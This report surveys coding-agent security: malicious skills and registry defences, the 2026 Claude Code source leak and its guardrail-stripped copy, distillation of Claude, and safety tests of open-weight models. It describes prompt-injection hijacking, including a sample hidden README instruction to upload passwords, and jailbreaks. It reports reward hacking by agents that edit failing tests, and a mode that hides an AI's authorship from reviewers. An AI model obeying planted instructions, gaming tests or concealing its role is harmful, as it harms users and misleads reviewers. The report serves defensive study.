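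The researchers checked the language model's classifications against 200 skills that people had labelled. Its precision was 86.7%, meaning that this share of the skills it flagged really had a problem, and its recall was 82.5%, the share of problem skills that it found. If those rates hold for the whole sample, the true share of vulnerable skills is:

26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

The false alarms and the missed cases therefore nearly cancel out. Skills with scripts were more likely to be vulnerable than those with only instructions, with an odds ratio of 2.12. (Odds compare vulnerable skills with safe ones, so the difference in probability is less than twofold-and-a-bit.)

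A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so these figures don't show how many skills are malicious. Barbaste and colleagues cite *SkillProbe* (2026) for the security problems of skill marketplaces. *SkillProbe* describes a later study that tested the behaviour of 98,380 skills and identified two kinds of attacker, those who steal data and those who take control of the agent.

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 highly malicious skills in an old copy of ClawHub, the main open registry of skills. Some installed malware and others sent out users' data. The researchers confirmed each case by hand but did not have time to review every skill their program had flagged, so the real number was probably higher. They counted republished copies of a skill separately, so the 76 skills perhaps represent fewer distinct attacks.

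Automatic scans can also exaggerate the danger. *Context Matters* (2026) points out that marketplaces flag a high share of skills, which could mean that many skills are malicious or that many of the flags are false alarms. It proposes examining the repository a skill comes from as well as the skill itself. For example, a skill that reads cloud passwords looks suspicious alone but makes sense in a cloud company's own repository.

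The evidence on MCP servers is weaker. TruthVouch (2026), a company that sells AI governance products, cites an unnamed scan of more than 500 servers, 38% of which had no authentication. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many were local servers, which may not need authentication.

### How registries responded

Registries and the developers of harnesses have added several kinds of protection:

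- ClawHub scans skills after publication, using VirusTotal to find known malware and a language model to analyse the code.
- Hermes sorts skills into built-in, trusted and community tiers. It scans a skill before installing it and can put it in quarantine.
- OpenClaw sends each installation through an approval process and verifies where the skill came from.
- Codex can ask the user to approve a plugin during a conversation before installing it from a marketplace.
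- The registry skills.sh displays risk ratings from outside security companies.

The ratings on skills.sh show that a skill is hard to judge by its files alone. Snyk's *add-skill* (2026) gives a medium risk rating to a skill that downloads other skills from any GitHub address the user supplies. The rating covers the downloader, but the skills it fetches may never have been audited. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *skill-add* (2026) gives the same rating to a similar skill, partly because an attacker might be able to make it write files outside the intended folder.

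A skill can also change after its audit. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Skills registry threat models* that several registries let publishers rename a skill, merge it with another or transfer it to a new owner. After an update, the skill on a user's computer may have a different owner, come from a different repository and declare different capabilities. A check at first installation would miss these changes. A registry could require users to consent again whenever the owner or capabilities change.

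Removing a harmful skill from one registry may not stop its spread. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), one marketplace indexes public skills directly from GitHub, so a skill that ClawHub had deleted could still be available there. The forks that use Open VSX share one registry for extensions, but skills have no shared registry where a deletion would protect all users.

### Whether a common format makes a common safeguard easier

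A common format makes it easier to check skills before installation. Every skill has a SKILL.md file in a predictable place, so one scanner can examine skills for all nine harnesses in Barbaste and colleagues' study. The skills.sh site supports products including Kilo, OpenCode, Roo Code, Trae and VS Code, so a warning there can reach users of all of them.

Protections that apply while a skill is running are much harder to share, because each harness has its own approval rules and sandbox. *Agent Skills in the Wild* recommends permission manifests, which list what a skill needs. The manifest for "release-notes", for instance, could list reading the project and contacting one website, and each harness would then have to block everything else. The manifest would give no protection in a harness that ignored it, as products now ignore fields they don't recognise.

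A manifest would therefore need a test of what each harness blocks. The existing skill validator checks only the file's header and naming rules. A stronger test could install a harmless skill that tries to contact a website not declared in its manifest, then record whether the harness stops it. Omnigent's tests of whether a harness respects a refusal suggest that such a check is feasible across products.

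A proposed extension called "Skills over MCP" would let an agent find and load skills through an MCP server, according to Model Context Protocol's draft overview. A harness that checks only whether the user trusts a project folder could miss these skills, so its developers would also need to decide which servers may supply instructions.

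## The Claude Code source leak of March 2026

On 31 March 2026, outsiders discovered that Anthropic had accidentally published the readable source code of Claude Code. Unlike developers who fork an open-source tool, they had no licence to reuse it. Some copied it anyway, and others used it as a guide for writing their own version. They could study every safeguard in that release's harness, but they could not merge later security fixes because Anthropic did not publish the source of later versions.

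### How a debugging file exposed the code

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Its engineers write the program in TypeScript, and a build tool converts it into JavaScript, strips out comments and shortens names, so a function called "checkCommandPermission" might become "q7". The code still runs but is hard to read.

A source map links each position in the compact code to the matching position in the original, so engineers can trace an error to the line they wrote. The map can also contain the original files or point to them. VentureBeat (2026) reported that version 2.1.88 of the Claude Code package included a 59.8 MB source map. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The archive held about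 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript.

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Boris Cherny, an engineer on Claude Code, said the team had done one of the manual steps in the release process incorrectly, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* instead blames a bug in Bun, the software that Claude Code is built on. Bun's creator denied this, according to AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026). The bug affects a web development server that Claude Code doesn't use.

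Anthropic had made a similar mistake in February 2025, when an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*.

### The first four days

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March, by 08:23 UTC | Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, posts a link to the code on X. |
| 31 March, 11:11 UTC | A developer creates free-code, a modified copy, on GitHub. |
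| 31 March | Anthropic confirms the leak and sends GitHub a takedown notice. |
| 1 April | Anthropic withdraws most of the notice. |
| 2 April | Cherny acknowledges that the notice hit legitimate projects by mistake. |
| 3 April | Claw Code's developers report that they have merged all nine parts of their rewrite. |

Anthropic also removed the faulty version from npm. The Hacker News (2026) reported that users could no longer download it.

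Accounts of the leak differ on the release date. *Inside Claude Code* gives 30 March, perhaps because of time zones. Shou's post appeared at 4:23 am in New York, which was 1:23 am in California, so a release two hours earlier would have fallen on 30 March there.

The reported numbers of copies differ far more. Kilo says the main copy had 82,000 forks before the takedown, but GitHub counted only about 8,100 repositories in the network it disabled. On GitHub, a fork is any user's linked copy of a repository, even if they never change it. Kilo's figure may be for Claw Code, which had more than 75,000 forks according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*.

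An attack unrelated to the source map added to the confusion that morning. Between 00:21 and 03:29 UTC, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a package that Claude Code relied on. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm in those three hours may have received a program that gives attackers remote access.

### What the files contained

The leak exposed the harness but not the parameters of any Claude model, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The files therefore did not contain the refusals trained into the models or the filters on Anthropic's servers.

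Developers who read the code found:

- the system prompts and about 40 tools, each with its own permission check
- more than 2,500 lines that check shell commands before they run
- a memory system that keeps a short index in the context, loads notes on a topic when needed and only searches old transcripts
- 44 switches for unreleased features, including KAIROS, an assistant that keeps working in the background, and ULTRAPLAN, which gives a model on a remote server up to 30 minutes to plan
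- decoy tools meant to spoil the data of anyone distilling Claude

The comments also contained measurements that Anthropic had not published. One was a false-claims rate of 29–30% for the eighth version of an internal model, up from 16.7% for the fourth. Another comment described a fault in compaction, the shortening of long conversations, which had failed at least 50 times in a row in 1,279 sessions and wasted about 250,000 model calls a day. The engineers fixed this by stopping after three failures, which a rival could immediately do too.

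The most controversial discovery was "Undercover Mode", which Anthropic's employees use when they contribute to public projects. It instructs the model to leave out internal names and any mention that it is an AI. According to Kilo, critics saw it as a tool for passing off AI work as human, while others thought it was mainly there to protect internal information. The instructions do both, and anyone who copied them could also hide an agent's part in a code change from reviewers.

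VentureBeat warned that attackers could use the leaked code for hooks and MCP servers to design projects that run commands before Claude Code shows its trust prompt, but it gave no example of such an attack. Kilo, which makes an open-source competitor to Claude Code, responded that readable code is easier to audit. Outsiders could look for flaws in the leaked version, but only Anthropic could fix them in Claude Code.

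### GitHub disables 8,100 repositories

Anthropic used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing material. The website usually complies before any court has considered the claim.

In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised to require copyright owners to investigate and list each infringing fork, because forks can differ a lot from the original. It now makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories (GitHub, 2025). According to GitHub's published notice, cited by the programmer's blog AkitaOnRails, GitHub disabled the whole network of 8,100 repositories because Anthropic had claimed that "all or most of the forks" infringed to the same extent. GitHub (2025) gave the same reason for applying an earlier Anthropic notice to 438 repositories.

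Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code. They were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which has examples and documentation but not the program's source. The developer Theo Browne lost access to a fork in which he had only edited a skill. The leaked copy was presumably part of the same fork network, so GitHub's software treated all the forks as related.

The next day, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore everything except the repository "nirholas/claude-code" and 96 listed forks. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2% of the original total.

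GitHub briefly disabled 8,100 repositories in response to a single takedown notice from Anthropic. Some later accounts, including *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), mistake the number of repositories for the number of notices. Jenkins also reports that 2,661 notices affected 47,288 GitHub repositories in 2025, or about 18 per notice. Anthropic's notice alone affected about a sixth as many repositories as all the notices of that year.

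The takedown made direct copies harder to find on GitHub, but it could not remove copies people had already downloaded. Someone also uploaded a modified copy to IPFS, a file-sharing network with no central host. According to Engineer's Codex, it is unresolved whether a DMCA notice can reach files there.

### Free-code, a copy with fewer safeguards

Several commentators reported that someone had removed guardrails from the leaked program. The developer's own description of free-code confirms that this was the aim. As listed by Ecosyste.ms (2026), an index of open-source projects, it promises a free build of Claude Code with "security-prompt guardrails stripped", all telemetry removed and all experimental features enabled. (Telemetry is data about a program's use that it sends to its maker.)

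That description doesn't show how much more dangerous free-code was than the original. The protections in the model and on Anthropic's servers would still apply to anyone using it with Claude, and nobody seems to have published a test comparing the two.

Free-code also fails the maintenance condition for survival. Its developer last changed it on 1 April, 29 hours after creating it. According to its description about two months later, the repository was blocked during a change of ownership. Anyone still running it would have any flaws in version 2.1.88, plus any that free-code's changes introduced.

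### Claw Code, a rewrite by coding agents

Within hours of the leak, Sigrid Jin, a South Korean developer, had coding agents rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. According to Shrivastava's *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again*, he used OpenAI's Codex through oh-my-codex, a tool that coordinates several agents. Jenkins adds that xAI, another Anthropic competitor, gave Jin usage credit for its Grok models, which he said greatly helped with the rewrite.

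Accounts differ on whether the takedown or the rewrite came first. Shrivastava writes that Jin did the rewrite after Anthropic had begun sending takedown notices. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, writes that Jin published it before GitHub could process the notices. Both may be right if he published in between.

By 2 April, the project had 142,829 stars on GitHub. People use stars as bookmarks, so the count indicates how many people noticed the project rather than how many used it. The developers claimed that it had reached 50,000 stars faster than any earlier repository, but AkitaOnRails could not confirm the record.

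OpenCode appears to predate the leak, although PiunikaWeb names it as another rewrite that grew out of the leak. Anthropic was already disputing access to Claude accounts with OpenCode's developers before 31 March.

Claw Code's developers soon moved from Python to Rust, a language often used for fast command-line programs. Their documentation shows how quickly the main safeguards appeared:

| Safeguard | Evidence in the project's files | Present by |
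|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Tests in which the user approves or refuses a shell command, and about 1,000 lines that check commands | 3 April 2026 |
| Sandbox | A source file for the sandbox, which the developers corrected during the rewrite | 3 April 2026 |
| Hooks | A roadmap entry about an unreliable test of hooks | 8 April 2026 |

The dates come from UltraWorkers' *Claw Code* (2026), a copy of the repository with its change history. UltraWorkers is the group that maintains the project. The 3 April change also replaced stubs, which are placeholders for unwritten code. People who installed Claw Code in its first days may therefore have had an interface that looked complete but lacked some of the functions behind it.

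All three safeguards were present in some form within nine days of the leak. The tests check that a refusal stops the command, so they are stronger evidence than a feature list. But the name of a sandbox file doesn't show whether the sandbox is on by default or what it blocks. Claw Code's command checks had less than half as many lines as Claude Code's, though they could be equally thorough because the two programs use different languages.

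On 10 April, the developers recorded another fault, "PowerShell permission over-escalation", which concerned commands for the Windows shell. The name could mean that commands got more access than they should have, or that the tool required more permission than the commands needed.

Claw Code's users could also stop using Anthropic's service, in which case neither the company's filters nor Claude's trained refusals applied. UltraWorkers had added instructions for using Alibaba's Qwen models by 8 April, and for connecting models running on the user's own computer by June. The June documentation links to a security page, which suggests continued maintenance.

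### Whether the rewrite is a clean-room copy

Jin called his program a clean-room rewrite. In a traditional clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes a specification of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the original code, writes a new program from the specification. This helps show that the second team copied the original's functionality and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, rather than the particular way they were expressed in code.

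Claw Code doesn't seem to meet this standard. According to AkitaOnRails, its developers acknowledged in their documentation that they had studied the exposed source and checked their version against a stored copy. AkitaOnRails therefore calls Claw Code an "inspired reimplementation".

Comparing the program with the original code weakens the clean-room claim, but it may have made the program safer. Developers who can read the original can see if it checks a command in five ways and theirs checks it in only three. A clean-room team works only from a specification, so it would not know about an obscure protection that whoever wrote the specification had left out.

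A proper clean-room rewrite used to take months, but Engineer's Codex points out that a coding agent can now rebuild a program's logic overnight from its tests. A developer could imitate the two teams by having one agent write the specification and another write the code, but Jenkins notes that nobody has yet applied the legal test of independent work to AI. It is also unclear whether the second agent would count as unexposed if its model had been trained on the original code.

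#### The copyright arguments

Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, argued that translating TypeScript into Python probably takes the result outside Anthropic's copyright. This seems too confident, because US copyright law also covers adaptations and translations. Changing the programming language doesn't by itself make a program independent. The outcome would depend on how much of the original's protected expression remained, which a court would have to determine by comparing the two programs.

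Even if Claw Code did copy protected material, its developers could argue that this was fair use, a US exception for certain kinds of copying. Jenkins goes through the main precedents:

- In cases involving Sega and Sony, courts allowed companies to copy code while studying how to make compatible products.
- In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse parts of a programming interface so that programmers could apply their existing skills in a new setting.
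- A later decision involving the Andy Warhol Foundation makes it less certain that Claw Code would count as transformative, meaning that it has a sufficiently new purpose.

Claw Code does much the same job as Claude Code, so the compatibility argument looks weak. Claw Code could also take paying customers from Anthropic, which counts against fair use.

Anthropic would also have difficulty claiming copyright in Claude Code, because US law protects only works with a human author and coding agents reportedly wrote about 90% of the code. Freire thinks Anthropic may still have copyright, with significant caveats. People may have designed the program and selected and edited what the agents produced, which could count as authorship. Code that an agent wrote with little human control might have no protection.

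The same rule affects Claw Code, since agents also wrote most of it. Its developers might be unable to stop others from copying it. Anthropic could still bring a claim against the developers, because a work can infringe someone else's copyright even if it has none of its own.

Critics also accused Anthropic of inconsistency because it had defended its use of copyrighted books to train models. Ball (2026), in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction*, sees nothing inherently hypocritical in defending one use and objecting to another. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case over those books, the judge largely accepted that training on purchased books was fair use. That ruling concerned training a model, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may rewrite leaked source code into a competing program.

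On 30 April, Jenkins called the position "legally untested". No court seems to have ruled on Claw Code as of late 2026. Anthropic's takedown notice targeted direct copies and left the rewrite online, but that doesn't mean Anthropic accepts the rewrite as legal. The company may have doubted it would win, or wanted to avoid the bad publicity of suing an open-source project.

### Malware posing as the leaked code

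Criminals also exploited interest in the leak. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* found that they had set up fake "leaked Claude Code" repositories within 24 hours. The downloads contained Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which routes criminals' internet traffic through the victim's computer. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* later reported a third program, PureLog Stealer.

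According to a summary of *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, one repository had 838 stars, 1,060 forks and at least 533 downloads of the latest malicious file. The number of infected computers could be lower, since not everyone who downloaded the file necessarily opened it, but earlier versions may have infected others. The leak gave the criminals new bait for a campaign they had been running since February, in which they had used more than 25 software brands.

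Someone looking for the real code had few ways to recognise a fake. Anthropic could not vouch for any copy, and takedowns had removed well-known ones. The malicious repository's many stars and forks made it look trustworthy. According to Kilo, other attackers registered npm packages with names like those of the packages needed to build the leaked program, so even people with the genuine source could install malware.

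### What rivals gained

Much of the leaked material was already available to competitors, although VentureBeat called the leak a blueprint that would let them build similar agents for a fraction of the cost. Every copy of the program contained readable prompts and compact JavaScript that could be understood with effort. The leak added the comments, the original names and the structure of the code, which would save a team time and help it understand why Anthropic's engineers had made particular choices.

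Ball suggests that rivals could use the leaked code to catch up with Claude in coding. A large gain on ordinary bug fixes is unlikely, since Liu and Han found that Claude Code did about as well on average as Mini-SWE-Agent. A rival could still benefit from how Claude Code manages memory, reduces costs and checks commands.

The unreleased features were harder to learn about by other means, but some of the ideas already existed elsewhere. Engineer's Codex describes KAIROS as Anthropic's answer to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that also runs in the background. A rival might learn more from the timing of Anthropic's plans than from the idea of a background agent.

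The leak's influence on particular products is difficult to trace. Codex had hooks by 10 March and apparently an approval reviewer by 27 March, so neither came from the leak. Codex also added deferred tool loading between the April and July editions of Barbaste and colleagues' study. That timing is consistent with copying from the leaked source, but OpenAI's developers could also have seen the feature by using Claude Code. Companies also have a reason not to record such copying, since a record would weaken any later claim that they had worked independently.

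Researchers were among those who most clearly benefited from the leak. Barbaste and colleagues could compare Claude Code's internal design with open-source harnesses only because the files were exposed. By late 2026, however, a developer who consults the leaked source to see how Claude Code handles permissions is reading code more than six months old.

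## Distillation and open-weight models

Distillation can copy some of Claude's abilities, which the leaked source code could not provide. Developers send a strong model many requests and train their own model on the replies. If they publish the new model's parameters, anyone can run it in a fork of Codex or any other compatible harness.

Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, though their developers also do a lot of training without distillation. A distilled model lacks the original provider's filters, and it may also refuse fewer requests and be easier to trick.

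### How coding ability passes between models

Suppose a company wants its own model to fix bugs as well as Claude does. Its developers could go through four steps:

1. They collect tasks, such as several thousand bugs in open-source projects, each with tests that fail until someone fixes the bug.
2. They have the stronger model (the teacher) attempt each task in a harness, and they record every message, tool call and tool result.
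3. They run the tests and keep only the transcripts in which the fix worked.
4. They fine-tune their own model (the student) on those transcripts, which means training an existing model further.

The training adjusts the student's parameters θ to make this number, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ_{s ∈ D} Σ_t m_t · log p_θ(s_t | s_1, …, s_{t−1})

Here D is the set of transcripts the developers kept, s_t is the t-th token of transcript s, and p_θ is the probability the student gives that token given the tokens before it. The value m_t is 1 for tokens the teacher wrote and 0 for all others, such as test output, so that the student learns to request a test run and not to invent its result. One of the teacher's tokens adds 0.69 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the student gave it 0.9. Training reduces the loss, which makes the student more likely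 to write what the teacher wrote in the same situation.

Transcripts of tool use are valuable because they record the programmer's steps, which the finished code doesn't show. In the earlier example of the shop's website, the published fix might be one changed line in the catalogue file. The transcript also contains the failing test, the search for the right file and perhaps a first edit that broke something else. A student model can learn from it what to do after an error. Developers can also use the test results to sort transcripts without reading them.

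A student model can also gain from a teacher without imitating its wording. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers who used Claude to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which the student makes its own attempts and gets a reward for good ones. In some requests, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a written rubric, and such grades can serve as the reward.

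AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude, which it doesn't sell in China. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

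| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities the requests targeted |
|---|---:|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and politically safe answers to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use and the coordination of agents |

MiniMax made almost four-fifths of the requests and targeted the abilities of a coding agent. When Anthropic released a new model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival can evidently start collecting a new model's outputs within a day of its release, although training on them takes longer.

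The companies reached Claude through proxy services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. A single prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst seems harmless, so Anthropic looked for patterns and found similar prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

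Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing also matched MiniMax's published product plans in that company's case.

These details make the accusation specific, but the post doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and uses the post to argue for export controls on chips. The figures don't show how much the student models gained. An exchange could be one short answer or a step in a long coding session, and the post doesn't compare any student model before and after training on Claude's outputs.

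### Later evidence and the Chinese response

OpenAI made similar accusations in early 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, White House official Michael Kratsios warned that such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory naming the three companies that Anthropic had accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the six had obtained billions of tokens through millions of requests involving Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy,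 according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The advisory has more authority than a competitor's complaint, but the agencies may have relied partly on records from the same American companies.

A Reuters investigation provides more independent evidence. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices, and corporate and government documents, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate the process. This is good evidence that distillation is a normal industrial practice in China, though it doesn't confirm that a particular company ran a particular campaign against Claude. Reuters adds that distillation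 can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

China called the American claims "unfounded accusations" and described distillation as a common technique, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Chinese officials had been slightly more conciliatory in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

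American developers also train their models on the output of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had been trained on Claude's output, some of Claude's behaviors could have passed to Inkling through it.

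So far, the US government has mostly threatened action over distillation itself rather than taken it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that the US could impose sanctions or use the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that no Chinese open-weight developer had been listed over distillation by mid-October.

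Later that month, two members of Congress introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. The Korea Times' *US bill names N. Korea, Iran among countries of concern* (2026) reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to start working with companies to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. A definition would be useful because a request that produces training data can look exactly like ordinary use.

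### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag in time. They find the closed model that scored about as well as a new open-weight model, then count the months between the two releases. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have made such comparisons, as has the research organisation Epoch AI.

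| What the test measured | Published in 2026 | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May | The leading models since January | 4 months on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Cyber ability (AISI) | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber ability (Epoch AI) | October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), which measures the lag using an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap averaged 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was three months, so the general lag had grown slightly.

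AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag on cyber tasks was 6–10 months for most of 2025 and had since narrowed. The later figure in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* doesn't necessarily mean the lag widened again, because Epoch and AISI use different tests.

For coding, the size of the gap depends heavily on the benchmark. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified and PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. PortBench involves much the same work as having an agent port a rival's coding tool. The model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result.

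| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 5.7 points on the public benchmark and by 36.3 on the private one. Its training data may have included some of the public solutions, or it may be worse at porting. Either way, the public score is a poor guide to how well it would do this kind of work. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

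Public benchmarks may understate the gap more generally, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that they do so by almost a factor of two. The paper also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse. Hosting problems are less likely to explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published.

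A model can be several months behind the leading models and still be good enough for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

### Open-weight models inside commercial tools

People may use an adapted open-weight model without having chosen one. Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, is a further-trained version of Kimi K2.5. Cursor acknowledged this only after the launch.

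Cost is one reason for a company to do this. At advertised prices, one of AISI's longest cyber tests cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But open-weight models are not always cheaper. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

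Composer's safeguards come from more than one company. It inherited trained refusals from Kimi K2.5, which Cursor's further training may have strengthened or weakened. Cursor also controls access to Composer, so it can filter requests and close accounts. When a user downloads Kimi K2.5 and runs it at home, no company can filter their requests or cut off their access.

### Why distillation can leave refusals behind

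Anthropic argues that models made by illicit distillation "are unlikely to retain those safeguards". Its post doesn't report a test of this, but the training method gives a reason to expect it. If the teacher refuses a task, the tests still fail, so the developers discard that transcript in the third step. The student then trains on thousands of examples of completed tasks and no refusals. It keeps whatever tendency to refuse it had before, though the new training may weaken it.

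Resistance to prompt injection could disappear in the same way. Suppose a project's README file contains a hidden instruction to upload the user's passwords, and the teacher ignores it. The student can learn from this only if the developers' tasks include such traps, and ordinary bug fixes rarely include them.

Distillation can pass on restrictions, but the student model's developer chooses which ones. To keep more of the teacher's caution, a developer could send it harmful requests and add its refusals to the training data. DeepSeek may have done something similar for its own purposes. Anthropic saw requests for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and thinks DeepSeek probably used them to steer its models away from censored topics.

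Measuring how distillation affects a model's resistance to misuse would require testing the same student model before and after distillation, with identical attacks. The government evaluations compare finished models from different developers, so they can show that a model is easy to misuse but not whether distillation made it so.

### Tests of open-weight models as agents

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 tested the model's refusals and its resistance to prompt injection, which CAISI calls "agent hijacking". The refusal tests used direct requests and longer tasks, with and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

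| Safeguard | How CAISI tested it | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to known hijacking attacks | The most effective of 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents, for 4 harmful tasks | No attack succeeded |
| Resistance to new hijacking attacks | A program searched for attacks tailored to the model, with 1 harmful task and 5 runs | Harder to hijack than other open-weight models, easier than closed US models |
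| Refusal of malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests with an openly harmful purpose, with and without a public jailbreak | Refused most of them |
| Refusal to develop exploits as an agent | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Refusal of sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without a public jailbreak | Answered more than US models did, fewer than other Chinese models did |

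The two cyber results suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts more to an openly stated harmful purpose than to the work requested. This is a serious limitation in a coding agent because an attacker can leave out the purpose and present each step as ordinary debugging.

The hijacking results are encouraging but narrow. The agents worked in a simulated office with invented emails and documents, using a simple harness. Injections in a repository's files might succeed more often, and a coding harness could make hijacking easier or harder. Still, CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to hijacking than leading American ones, and GLM-5.2's results show that an open-weight model can do better than DeepSeek's did.

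The comparison with American models mixes the effects of trained refusals and added filters. CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' filters switched on and the open-weight models without any added filters, so the results can't show how the trained refusals alone compare. They do reflect the change a user makes when moving a harness from a provider's service to a model on their own server.

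Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more capable than GLM-5.2, and its refusals were no more effective in a similar test. In a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI (2026), Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the full 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

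A newer public tracker of risks in AI agents, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, covers more companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the share of prompt-injection tests in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The highest rate was 94.3%, for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia, so poor resistance is not limited to Chinese models.

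Keeping the weights closed doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Gray Swan also measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task, as when a coding agent edits a failing test. The open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a closed model, cheated in 62.8% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8%.

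### What a user loses by running the model locally

Anyone who has a model's weights can alter them, and both AISI and CAISI warn that this can remove the model's refusals. AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse. CAISI tested only unaltered models, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models.

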